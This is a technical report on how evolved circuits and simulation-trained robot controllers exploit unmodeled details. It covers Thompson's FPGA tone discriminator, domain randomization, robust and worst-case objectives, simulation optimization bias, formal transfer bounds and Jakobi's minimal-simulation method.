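# Domain randomization and robustness methods for evolved hardware: which loopholes each one closes

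## How optimizers exploit details nobody modeled

Domain randomization and an older family of methods from evolved hardware both aim to keep a design working outside the conditions of the computer search that produced it. The designs are mostly electronic circuits and robot controllers. The search procedure, or optimizer, tries many candidates, scores each one using a rule written by people, and uses the scores to choose what to try next.

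A score records how a candidate did during the test. If a stray capacitance on the test chip or a fault in how a simulator handles collisions helps the candidate, the score rises just as it would for a sound design. The two cases can't be distinguished by score, and often the designers can't tell them apart either, since they never modeled the detail and may not know it exists. The design then stops working when someone moves it to an environment without that detail.

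Two kinds of optimizer matter most here. The first, a genetic algorithm, keeps a population of candidates, each coded as a string of symbols called its genotype. The algorithm gives every candidate a score, called its fitness, and lets the fitter ones have more offspring. It changes the offspring at random, either by altering a few symbols (mutation) or by joining part of one parent's string to part of another's (crossover). One round of this is called a generation.

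Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single candidate instead of breeding many. A program called the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, a learning rule changes the agent's policy, which maps its observations to actions, so that its total reward rises. Reward serves the same purpose as fitness in a genetic algorithm and has the same weakness.

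Both methods need a great many trials. Trials on a physical robot are slow and wear the robot out, so researchers commonly run them in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings would behave. No simulator gets everything right, and the reality gap is the performance that a design loses when it goes from the simulator to the real world. (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, use the term a little differently, for the distance between the simulated behavior and the real behavior.)

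Evolving a circuit doesn't require a simulator. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip with a grid of small logic cells, and bits in its configuration memory determine what each cell computes and where its inputs come from. Changing the bits turns the same chip into a different circuit. A genetic algorithm can therefore treat the bits as the genotype, load each candidate into a real chip, and measure the voltage at the output pin. Researchers call this intrinsic evolution. It removes the simulator but not the whole reality gap, because the chip on the test bench still differs from every other chip.

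*Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) explains why human designers rarely exploit details missing from their models. A digital designer treats transistors as switches that are either on or off. Real transistors pass through all the voltages in between, so the on/off model holds only if the designer stops those transitions from affecting the result. Designers usually do this with a clock signal, which makes each part of the circuit wait until the others have settled. They can then safely ignore what the model leaves out. A genetic algorithm that works from measurements of a real chip needs no model, so it has no need to suppress anything. Thompson and colleagues saw this as an opportunity to use physics that designers normally suppress, but much of that physics differs from chip to chip.

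### Thompson's tone discriminator

In the best-known experiment in the field, evolution made extensive use of details nobody had modeled. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes a circuit that distinguishes two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz. The output had to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other, but either tone could have either voltage.

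The task would be trivial with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor to time the input against, but Thompson allowed only 100 logic cells. Each cell passes a signal on within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slow tone lasts a millisecond, so the circuit had to judge the input over a period far longer than any cell's delay. Thompson writes that many people thought this would not be possible.

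The experiment used a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 grid of cells on a Xilinx XC6216 chip. Each cell connects to its four neighbors and can compute any logical function of two inputs and a few functions of three. Eighteen bits per cell set its function and routing, so the genotype has 1,800 bits. No setting of those bits can damage the chip, so the search could run without anyone checking the candidates first.

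A desktop PC ran the genetic algorithm on a population of 50, starting from random strings. The fittest member passed unchanged into the next generation. Offspring took the other 49 places, with the top-ranked parent expecting twice as many as the middle-ranked one, a crossover probability of 0.7, and an average of 2.7 mutated bits per genotype. Each test took five seconds. The equipment reset the chip, loaded the candidate, and played five half-second bursts of each tone in an order that it reshuffled every time, while an analog integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If *i* is the integrator's reading at the end of a burst, the fitness was proportional to

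| k₁ × (sum of *i* over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of *i* over the 10 kHz bursts) |

which is large when the average output voltage differs a lot between the two tones, in either direction.

With k₁ and k₂ both equal to 1, a circuit that only connected the input to the output earned some fitness, because the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The search could not escape this useless solution. Thompson therefore measured the discrepancy and set k₁ to 1/30,730.746 and k₂ to 1/30,527.973, values that differ by less than 1% and give a plain wire a score of zero. An earlier version of the test, which checked only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, had also failed. Thompson's explanation is that the test has to reward very small improvements.

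The best of the first 50 candidates put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 1,100, the output stayed almost perfectly high for the slow tone, but that arrangement did not last. At generation 2,550, the oscilloscope showed waveforms that, in Thompson's words, would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The cells were working as high-gain analog amplifiers, which is what logic gates are without the design constraints that make them behave digitally. The last visible fault, an infrequent spike, disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000, two to three weeks in all, and kept the best circuit of that generation, whose output looked perfect on the oscilloscope.

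Thompson then worked out which cells the circuit needed. He first ruled out about half of the 100 because they had no path to the output pin. Next, a program froze cells at constant values one at a time and kept each one frozen if performance held up. Some cells had so small an effect that Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes to catch the resulting spikes. This process left 32 working cells. A few of these had no path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson froze them. Most of those few had a small effect, but freezing one badly degraded the behavior, even though no neighbor took its computed value as an input. Two live signals did pass through that cell on their way elsewhere. Thompson suspected that these cells affected neighboring components through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

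The circuit's only time reference is the speed of its own components, which depends on temperature. During the search, the chip's case stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb. At 43 °C, the output for the fast tone, which should have been a steady 5 volts, dropped to 0 for a small fraction of the time. When Thompson cooled the chip to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening, the slow tone produced the opposite fault. Heat and cold shift the frequency at which the output changes over, but the failures were mild because the circuit had a margin: at its normal temperature, it gave a steady 0 volts for anything below 1.6 kHz and a steady 5 volts for anything above 4.5 kHz.

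The experiment can't establish why the circuit tolerated 10 degrees of variation. Thompson leans toward the explanation that the temperature varied that much during the search. But the margin around the two test tones might have covered that range anyway, and there was no second run at a constant temperature for comparison.

The temperature had varied during evolution, but the piece of silicon had stayed the same for all 5,000 generations. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations in the new region restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original corner, the circuit that had been best in the new region got worse, but another member worked perfectly.

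Recovering from the 7% loss took 100 generations, a short time next to 5,000, but it depended on having a whole population to draw on. A manufacturer who had to run even a short search for every chip sold would not have a design in the usual sense. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type.

### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and Paul Layzell later worked out most of how the circuit operates. They first drew it as an ordinary logic diagram, which has three parts. Parts A and B contain feedback loops. Whenever the input goes high, the logic breaks all of those loops, and both parts settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds. Part C holds the output steady. They also found that the circuit responds correctly to a single pulse, which the fitness test did not require. Within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output takes the right value for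 the pulse's length.

The input pulse, which is the high half of each cycle, lasts 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. The circuit appears inactive for nearly all of that time, yet the output's behavior at the end depends on how long the pulse lasted. Thompson and Layzell searched thoroughly for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed a signal from each feedback loop to an outside pin, one at a time, and saw no change. They designed a small detector on the chip for pulses too short to observe directly, and it detected none. They also simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances, and built a copy from separate chips, but neither reproduced the successful behavior.

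Thompson and Layzell could explain what happens after the pulse. Part A starts to oscillate, slightly differently depending on the pulse's length, and parts B and C turn roughly the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation into a steady high or low. The delays on the connections from A to B and C are critical. The puzzling cells without a wired path to the output all lie on or right next to those connections, and varying the delays in simulation had a similar effect to interfering with the cells, so the cells apparently fine-tune the timing. They also found that every high half-cycle of the input resets the whole circuit to the same state, which makes a fault that builds up slowly over hours very unlikely.

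They could not explain why part A starts differently after a long pulse than after a short one. They ruled out circulating pulses, gates stuck halfway between their two states, and the chip heating itself. They were not sure, but one guess was that some unknown parasitic capacitance (unintended capacitance from the physical layout) slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

An engineer who wanted to prevent this dependence by varying the relevant property in a simulator would not have known which property to vary. Two specialists who had the finished circuit did not know either. Testing on several real chips does not require this knowledge, because real chips already have the property, whatever it is.

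One run on one chip is weak evidence, but other groups have found the same sensitivity. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports evolved FPGA circuits whose frequency depended on temperature and on the individual chip. Work at this level of detail then largely stopped for two decades, because Xilinx discontinued the chip and manufacturers stopped documenting what the configuration bits do. After reverse engineers decoded a newer FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, Whitley and colleagues evolved a pulse oscillator on one and loaded it into three others of the same model. It gave no measurable output on two of them and ran at about 30 kHz on the third, completely different from the frequency it had evolved to produce. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, until the output dropped to zero. The evolved behavior returned when the chip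 cooled.

That is a far worse failure than Thompson's 7%, though the comparison is loose because the circuits had different tasks and this oscillator was unsteady even on the chip it evolved on. A control that Whitley and colleagues ran first is perhaps more informative. They loaded one hand-made oscillator into four nominally identical FPGAs in the same room, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. Clocking masks variation of that size in a conventional design, but all of it affects a circuit that keeps time by its own delays. In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan report evolving the tone discriminator again on the iCE40, with a setup that reconfigures the chip more than 130 times as fast as earlier approaches.

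### The remedies, and four kinds of loophole

When the first circuit was finished, Thompson already had a plan to fix the problem, which was to take about ten FPGAs from separate batches, hold them at different temperatures, allow a range of supply voltages, and score each candidate on its performance across all of them. Scoring each candidate on several chips, temperatures, voltages or positions instead of one is called multi-condition evaluation. The range of conditions in which the circuit must work is its operational envelope. Thompson did not promise success, since no set of tests can include every combination of conditions, but expected that a general solution could be made easier for the search to reach than a specialized one. Thompson later evolved circuits on several chips at once.

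Noise injection randomly disturbs signals, components or forces during evaluation or training, so that designs that need exact values score badly. Thompson and colleagues emphasize a second use of noise, which is to blur the differences in fitness between similar genotypes. This can give the search a smoother slope to climb.

The other remedies belong mainly to robotics. A minimal simulation models only what the wanted behavior needs and randomly varies everything else so that the controller can't rely on it. The designer chooses in advance which features of the real world the controller may rely on, called the base set. Domain randomization trains a policy in a simulator that randomly redraws its physical or visual parameters, such as friction, mass and lighting, usually for each episode (one attempt at the task). Robust reinforcement learning also uses a set of possible environments, but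 it trains the policy to perform well in the worst of them, or nearly the worst, while domain randomization normally optimizes average performance.

All five change the conditions under which the optimizer collects its scores. Whether that helps depends on the loophole. There is no standard way of sorting loopholes for this purpose, and the following four kinds are this report's own:

- A varied detail differs between training conditions, so that relying on it costs score. Temperature was one in Thompson's laboratory: a circuit that worked only at exactly 31 °C would have lost fitness whenever the room warmed up.
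- A fixed detail is the same in every training condition but different in use. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator when, according to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the search produced a circuit that picked up the hum of a nearby computer and passed it on to the oscilloscope.
- Dependence on added noise is a design's reliance on the very randomness that was supposed to make it robust. A simulated robot might get out of corners only because noise in its motors keeps jolting it loose, and would then stay stuck in a real corner with smoother motors.
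- A scoring flaw is a fault in the score itself, which pays for something other than the intended task under every condition. The oscillators in *Evolving oscillators in silico* met their fitness goal by aliasing: they ran at a multiple of the target frequency, and the measurement registered it as the target.

The first two kinds describe a relation between the design and its tests, so the same physical fact can change from one to the other. The quirks of a single chip were a fixed detail in Thompson's experiment. If he had tested each circuit on ten chips, those quirks would have become a varied detail, while anything all ten chips had in common would have stayed fixed. For instance, an oscilloscope was attached to Thompson's output pin throughout the run, and testing on ten chips with an oscilloscope on each would not have shown whether the circuit needed one. The plain wire from input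 to output is different, since it would have earned its undeserved fitness on all ten chips if they were measured with the same type of integrator and without the corrected constants.

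## What each method optimizes, written as formulas

Each of the five methods has the search maximize a different quantity. Writing these quantities in the same notation makes it easier to see which loopholes each method could close even with a perfect search.

Let θ (theta) be a design, meaning the configuration bits of an FPGA or the adjustable numbers in a robot's policy. Let ξ (xi) be the conditions of a test, such as the chip, the temperature or the friction of the floor. J(θ, ξ) is the score of design θ under conditions ξ, averaged over any remaining randomness in the test. In reinforcement learning, J is the expected return, where the return is the sum of an episode's rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues use these symbols in their review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, and they work equally well for evolved circuits if J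 is the fitness.

| Method | What the search maximizes by choosing θ |
|---|---|
| One condition | J(θ, ξ₁) |
| Average over a distribution p (domain randomization) | E[J(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p |
| Minimum over a finite set (worst chip) | the lowest of J(θ, ξ₁), …, J(θ, ξₙ) |
| Minimum over an uncertainty set U (robust Markov decision process) | the lowest J(θ, ξ) for any ξ in U |
| Average of the worst fraction α (conditional value at risk) | the mean of J(θ, ξ) over the fraction α of conditions where θ does worst |
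| Game against an adversary φ | the lowest J(θ, φ) that any permitted adversary φ can cause |

Thompson's tone discriminator experiment maximized something close to the first formula. The later plan for ten chips fits the second formula if the experimenter adds up the ten scores, or the third if the experimenter keeps only the lowest.

The uncertainty set needs more explanation. Theorists describe an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a table of probabilities for the next state. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published treatments of the case where the designer knows that table only roughly. The designer starts from a nominal table, defines a set U of tables near it, and looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst table in U. The value V of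 a state s then satisfies

V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) }

where r is the reward, γ (gamma) is a discount factor slightly below 1, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Without the inner minimum, this is the standard equation of reinforcement learning.

This form of the equation requires U to be "rectangular", meaning that the worst table for one state and action puts no restriction on the worst table for another. Friction doesn't fit this assumption, because a floor that is slippery at one step is usually slippery at the next. A rectangular set can include a floor that is slippery exactly when the robot pushes off and sticky when it tries to slide. The resulting policy guards against combinations that never occur, and may perform worse as a result.

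Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, lies between the average and the minimum. It equals the average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks toward 0. The training method EPOpt has an objective of this kind, as Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) note in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*.

In the game, φ is a second policy, which earns reward when the first one fails. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, it pushes on the simulated robot with limited force. The formula is again a minimum, but only on paper: in practice the adversary is itself the product of an imperfect search, so the score that it leaves standing may be higher than the true worst case. The line between this and the previous method is blurry. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025),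 a review, the simulators with the lowest return in an ensemble effectively serve as adversarial samples. (Trials of both come later.)

### Three designs on four chips

To see where these formulas give different results, suppose an engineer tests three designs on four chips, with a maximum score of 1.00.

| Design | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 | Chip 4 | Average | Worst-half average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
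| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Design A beats design B under the average, even though A relies on a quirk that the first three chips have and the fourth lacks. The quirk is a varied detail, so relying on it does lower A's score, but A scores 0.20 higher than B on three chips and 0.40 lower on only one. A would still beat B as long as fewer than one chip in three lacked the quirk. B beats A under the minimum and the worst-half average, and the two tie at 0.80 under the average of the worst three chips.

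Whether A or B is better depends on how the chip will be used. A manufacturer who can test every chip and throw out the bad ones should probably prefer A, while someone installing a single untested chip where nobody can reach it should probably prefer B. Varying a detail does not by itself stop a search from exploiting it.

Design C gets its perfect score through a scoring flaw, as Thompson's plain wire got its fitness. It wins under every rule because, in all the formulas in the first table, raising a design's score in one condition never lowers the total, so a design with the maximum score everywhere can't lose. Any other rule with this property would have the same problem, so the fix has to be a change to J.

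The formulas fail to penalize reliance on a fixed detail for another reason. They depend on θ only through its scores in the training conditions, so a design that scores 0.80 on each chip only because an oscilloscope is attached ties with B under every rule. They miss dependence on added noise for much the same reason. If every training condition includes the noise, the scores don't show how a design performs without it.

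### How many chips are enough

The example assumed that one of the four chips lacked the quirk. If a fraction q of all chips have the quirk and the engineer picks n chips at random, the chance that all n have it is qⁿ. When they all have it, a design that relies on the quirk works on every chip tested.

| Fraction of chips with the quirk (q) | Chance of missing the problem with 5 chips | With 10 chips | Chips needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
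|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 299 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no number is enough |

Five chips will therefore usually expose a circuit's reliance on a quirk that half of all chips have, but will often miss reliance on one that 90% have. The calculation assumes independent draws. Ten chips from one wafer may be so similar that they provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones, so it is better to use separate batches, as Thompson planned.

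Detecting A's failures doesn't necessarily fix the problem, either. If A fails on one chip in ten, its long-run average is 0.94, which is still higher than B's.

The formula qⁿ understates the risk, because it gives the chance that a single design chosen in advance will pass, while a search tries thousands. Suppose that 100 candidates each rely on a different quirk, that half of all chips have any given quirk, and that the quirks are independent. Each candidate has only a 3% chance of passing on all five chips. But the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰⁰, or about 96%, and the search will find and keep it.

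### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore and colleagues give this selection effect a general form. Let J(θ) be the true average of a design θ over the whole distribution p, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over n simulators drawn from p. If someone fixes θ before drawing the simulators, Ĵₙ(θ) is an unbiased estimate of J(θ), which means it is too high on some draws and too low on others, but right on average.

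But the search picks θ after the draw. Let θ₀ be the design with the highest true average. Since θ₀ is one of the candidates, the search's winner scores at least as well as θ₀ on the sampled simulators:

max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ≥ Ĵₙ(θ₀)

Now average both sides over all the samples that might have come up. The right side becomes J(θ₀), which is the best true average that any design has. Therefore

E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of J(θ) ≥ 0

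The left side of this inequality is the simulation optimization bias. Muratore and colleagues derive this result from Jensen's inequality, a more general form of the same step. They describe the bias as always positive, but it can be zero if one design is the best on every possible sample.

If one chip in four breaks design A, the true averages are 0.85 for A and 0.80 for B. An engineer who tests both designs on one random chip will pick A three times out of four, with a score of 1.00, and B otherwise, with a score of 0.80. The winning score averages 0.95, so the bias is 0.10 relative to A's true average, the higher of the two. With two random chips the winning score averages 0.9125, and with three about 0.884. The average drop from the winner's test score to its performance in use is slightly larger than the bias, because the winner is sometimes B, which has the lower true average.

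The bias never grows as n increases. Leaving out each of n + 1 simulators in turn gives n + 1 samples of size n. A design's average score over the full set equals the mean of its average scores on these samples. Picking the best design for each sample separately gives a mean score at least as high as picking one design for all of them, so the expected winning score on n simulators is at least as high as on n + 1.

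Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult who does not know whether they are on Mars or Venus and wants to set the spring to fly as low as possible on average. A random sample will contain Mars too often or too rarely, so the best setting for the sample is slightly wrong for the true probabilities. With 30 sampled cases, the bias was still about 0.9 meters of height.

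Their training algorithm, SPOTA, uses a related quantity to decide when to stop. It trains one candidate policy on one set of random simulators, trains several reference policies on other sets, and measures how far the candidate falls short of each reference on that reference's simulators. From these differences it estimates an upper limit on the candidate's shortfall. If the limit is too high, training starts again with more simulators.

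All of this assumes that the target environment comes from the same distribution p as the simulators. Muratore and colleagues introduce the bias to describe how optimizers exploit faulty physics models, but the formula covers only faults that vary between sampled simulators. If every simulator handles collisions wrongly in the same way, both J(θ) and Ĵₙ(θ) contain the error, and the bias can shrink to zero even if the robot still falls over in the target environment.

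### What theory proves about the remaining gap

A high minimum score limits how bad failures can be. If a design scores at least v everywhere in U, and the real conditions lie in U, then its real score is at least v. A high average limits how common failures can be. For example, if scores can't exceed 1.00 and the average is 0.85, at most a quarter of the conditions can score 0.40 or lower, because a larger share would pull the average below 0.85. Design A sits exactly at this limit. Neither guarantee holds if the real conditions lie outside the training set.

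*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves much more, from stronger assumptions. The simulator is a set of M different MDPs, and one of them is exactly the real world, though nobody knows which. Training finds the policy with the highest average return over the set. This policy may use memory, so it can act on everything it has observed since the episode began. The gap is the best possible return in the real world minus the policy's return there. An episode has H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so the worst possible gap is H.

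They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, so no mistake is permanent. They show that without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. Many robots violate the assumption because they can't recover from some mistakes, such as falling off a table.

Much of the proof uses a short lemma. Suppose some policy, however it was constructed, has a gap of at most C in each of the M simulators. Its gaps then add up to at most M × C. The policy with the best average has the smallest total gap, so its total is also at most M × C. Since no gap can be negative, its gap in any one simulator, including the real one, is at most M × C. The factor M appears because averaging lets a policy concentrate all its failures in one simulator. In the example with four chips (without the cheating design C), B falls short of a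 perfect score by 0.20 on every chip, so the design with the best average can fall short by at most 0.80 on any one chip. That design is A, which falls short by 0.60 on one chip.

The rest of the proof constructs good policies to put into the lemma. If any two simulators differ noticeably in at least one state and action, a policy can run experiments at the start of the episode, work out which simulator it is in, and then behave optimally. The gap then grows only like a power of log H. If some simulators are nearly indistinguishable, Chen and colleagues still get a gap of order

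D × √(M³ H log(MH))

which grows more slowly than H, so the loss per step goes to zero in long episodes. They also show that, in the worst case, no policy can do better than order √(DMH).

The policies in the proof identify the details that domain randomization varies and then rely on them. They need memory to do this. A policy without memory can't adapt to the simulator it is in, and Chen and colleagues conclude that its worst-case loss stays proportional to H.

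Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound improves on the trivial bound H only when H is larger than D²M³. With 100 simulators and D = 10, that means 100 million steps, or more than eleven days for a controller that makes 100 decisions a second. The true gap may be far smaller, since this is only an upper bound, but the theorem doesn't explain why domain randomization works in episodes that last a minute.

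Real simulators have continuous parameters, and no random draw will match the real values exactly. Chen and colleagues therefore assume smoothness, meaning that near the real world, small changes in the environment cause only small changes in the policy's return. The denominator of the bound then includes the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one. If ten independent parameters must each fall within a particular tenth of their range, that probability is one in ten billion. Randomizing more parameters makes the set of simulators more likely to include the real world, but weakens the guarantee when it does.

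An obvious response is to use real data to choose the distribution. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyze a method that takes recorded transitions from the real system and fits a bell-shaped distribution over the simulator's parameters, choosing the one that makes the recordings most probable. They prove that, as the data grow, the fitted distribution closes in on the true parameters and its spread goes to zero. (They also tighten one of Chen and colleagues' bounds, replacing log³(MH) with log(MH) for well-separated simulators.)

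Their main theorem assumes that the real system is one of the simulators, that the parameters have known limits, and that the simulator's predictions change continuously with the parameters. It also assumes that every recorded transition has some minimum probability under every candidate distribution, and that the data suffice to tell the true parameters from all others. Fickinger and colleagues relax several of these assumptions. If the recordings never include a situation where two parameter settings behave differently, the method can only narrow the choice to the settings that fit. If the real system isn't among the simulators, the fit still converges, but to whichever distribution best imitates the recordings. The randomization can then narrow around a wrong model, and the convergence doesn't reveal the error.

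### Exact results for linear systems

The clearest comparison of the objectives comes from a much simpler problem, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). The next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and the control input, plus random noise, and the cost is a weighted sum of squares of the state and the input. If a controller fails to stabilize the system, the state grows without limit and the cost is infinite.

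*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to design a controller for an unknown linear system after estimating its coefficients from N experiments. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact, which corresponds to testing in one condition. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over a region around the estimate. Robust control minimizes the worst-case excess cost over the same region, where the excess is the controller's cost minus the lowest possible cost for each system.

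For all three methods, the excess cost on the real system eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Domain randomization and certainty equivalence reach the best rate any method can achieve, up to a constant factor. The bound for robust control is larger. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that preparing for the worst case really does worsen performance, but they have no proof.

With little data, the order changes. In one of their examples, the state multiplies by 1.05 at each step without control, and the engineer's estimate is 1.01. The optimal controller for 1.01 subtracts 0.0424 times the state, so the real state still multiplies by 1.0076 at each step and slowly grows without limit. A robust controller designed for any range within 0.3 to 1.8 that includes the true value keeps the system stable. Fujinami and colleagues prove that robust control can need fewer experiments than certainty equivalence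 before its guarantee applies. In 500 simulated repetitions on a system with three state variables, domain randomization shared this advantage, but they could not prove that it always does.

How much protection an average gives depends on how heavily the score penalizes failure. Design A could have a good average despite its bad chip because a score of 0.40 is a limited penalty. When instability has infinite cost, a controller that is unstable on even a small share of the sampled systems has an infinite average cost, so the average rules it out just as the worst case does.

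Later papers examine whether an algorithm can find the best average, which Chen and colleagues assumed. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that ordinary gradient descent reaches the optimum if the sampled systems are similar enough. In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) give a faster type of algorithm and show that its steps can always be chosen to keep every sampled system stable. They assume that a single controller can stabilize all the sampled systems, and they start from one that does. Their stability result covers only the sampled systems, which may not include the real one.

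Recent work on worst-case objectives has the same restriction. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) bounds the number of samples needed to learn a nearly optimal robust policy when U contains all the tables within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) of the nominal one. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives finite-sample guarantees for other rectangular sets and for rewards averaged over unlimited time. These theorems concern how well a learner can solve the robust problem, but whether U includes the real world depends on how U was chosen.

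Fujinami and colleagues' theorems require the real system to be linear and to lie within the sampled region with high probability. They think a key reason domain randomization succeeds in robotics is that it tolerates models of the wrong form, but they leave that case to future work. It is also the most important case for evolved circuits like the tone discriminator, which depend on physics that nobody has identified.

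### Guarantees for a real world outside the set

There are two ways to drop the assumption, and both have a price. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, consider robots that have to keep some cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. Averaging is risky here. If the shortfall from 1.00 were a cost with a limit of 0.20, design A would pass with an average of 0.15 and then incur 0.60 on the fourth chip. As and colleagues prove that

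real cost ≤ average simulated cost + K × average distance between the simulated and real dynamics

where K depends on the discount factor and on how sharply the future cost changes with the state. The real world need not be one of the simulators. The trouble is that nobody knows the distance. SPiDR therefore substitutes the disagreement among several random simulators about the next state, times a constant, and adds this to the cost during training, so that the policy avoids situations where the simulators disagree.

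That is a sensible substitute for details that vary across the simulators, but it can't work for details that are fixed. If noiseless simulators all have the same error, their disagreement is zero, and no constant will make it large enough. As and colleagues do state that their estimate needs a limit on the mismatch and works best when the real environment is close to the simulated ones.

The other way is to test on the real system. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) starts with a policy that already runs safely and a candidate, trained in simulation, that might replace it. The method reweights recordings of the old policy to get an unbiased estimate of the candidate's real cost, so the candidate does not act during the test. If the candidate would have chosen the recorded actions twice as often, their costs count double. The candidate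 goes into service only if an upper confidence limit on its real cost is below the permitted maximum. To control the total risk over an unlimited series of updates, the tests share a fixed error budget. In the simplest version, the first test gets 1/2 of the budget, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on, and these shares add up to 1.

This guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's quality, although a poor simulator tends to produce candidates that need more real data to pass. It assumes that the first policy is safe, that costs have a maximum, that the weights have a known maximum (so the candidate can't differ too much from the old policy), and that the candidate's training did not use the recordings. A simulator fault that was a fixed detail during training now counts against the candidate if it affects the recorded costs. A detail of the real environment that stays the same throughout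 the recordings and changes later is still a fixed detail, and the test can't detect damage that the cost measurement misses.

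## The argument for minimal simulations

Most of the guarantees in the previous section require the real world to be one of the training conditions, or close to one. In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Nick Jakobi argues that a simulation can be wrong about most of what a robot might do and still produce a controller that works in reality. A controller, here a small neural network, turns sensor readings into motor commands; reinforcement learning researchers would call it a policy. It must rely only on features that the designer modeled on purpose, and it must tolerate errors in how they are modeled.

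Evolution on a real robot takes too long, but critics had argued that as robots grew more complicated, a trustworthy simulator would become too slow and too hard to build to be worthwhile. Jakobi, then at the University of Sussex, sought to avoid both problems with minimal simulations, which are fast and easy to build because they leave out most of the world.

### The base set and the seven steps

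For a wheeled robot that has to avoid walls, the base set (the real-world features that the controller may rely on) might include how the wheels move the body and how an infrared reading changes near a wall. Any working simulation also contains features that exist only to make the program run or keep it consistent. Jakobi calls these implementation aspects, and the behavior shouldn't depend on them.

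A controller is "base set exclusive" if it depends only on the base set and not on any implementation aspect. It is "base set robust" if it still works when the real base set differs somewhat from the designer's model.

If a controller scores well in every trial while the implementation aspects change at random between trials, it can't depend on them, because a controller that did would fail when they changed. If it also scores well while the modeled base set varies within some range, it tolerates modeling errors within that range. So if the real base set lies within that range too, the controller either ignores or tolerates every remaining difference between simulation and reality, and it should work on the robot.

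Muratore and colleagues quote a blunter version, Jakobi's "radical envelope of noise hypothesis", which holds that "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" the simulations are if controllers are reliably fit in them. That sounds like a license for any bad simulator. In the octopod report, though, the designer has to do a good deal of work before "reliably fit" means anything. Jakobi divides this work into seven steps:

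1. Define the behavior precisely, including the range of environments in which the robot must perform it.
2. Identify the base set and, if possible, how its members affect each other and respond to the motors.
3. Model those interactions. The model has to be accurate only while the robot is performing the behavior. Elsewhere, the designer can distort it to give evolution a smoother slope to climb.
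4. Model enough of the way the base set affects the controller's inputs. Several choices may work, and the choice affects which strategies can evolve.
5. Design a fitness test that gives the maximum score only to controllers that perform the behavior reliably, over enough varied trials to be confident of it.
6. Vary every implementation aspect from trial to trial, so much that no controller can score reliably while depending on one. This makes the survivors base set exclusive.
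7. Vary every base set aspect as well, enough to cover the likely modeling errors but not so much that no reliable controller evolves. This makes the survivors base set robust.

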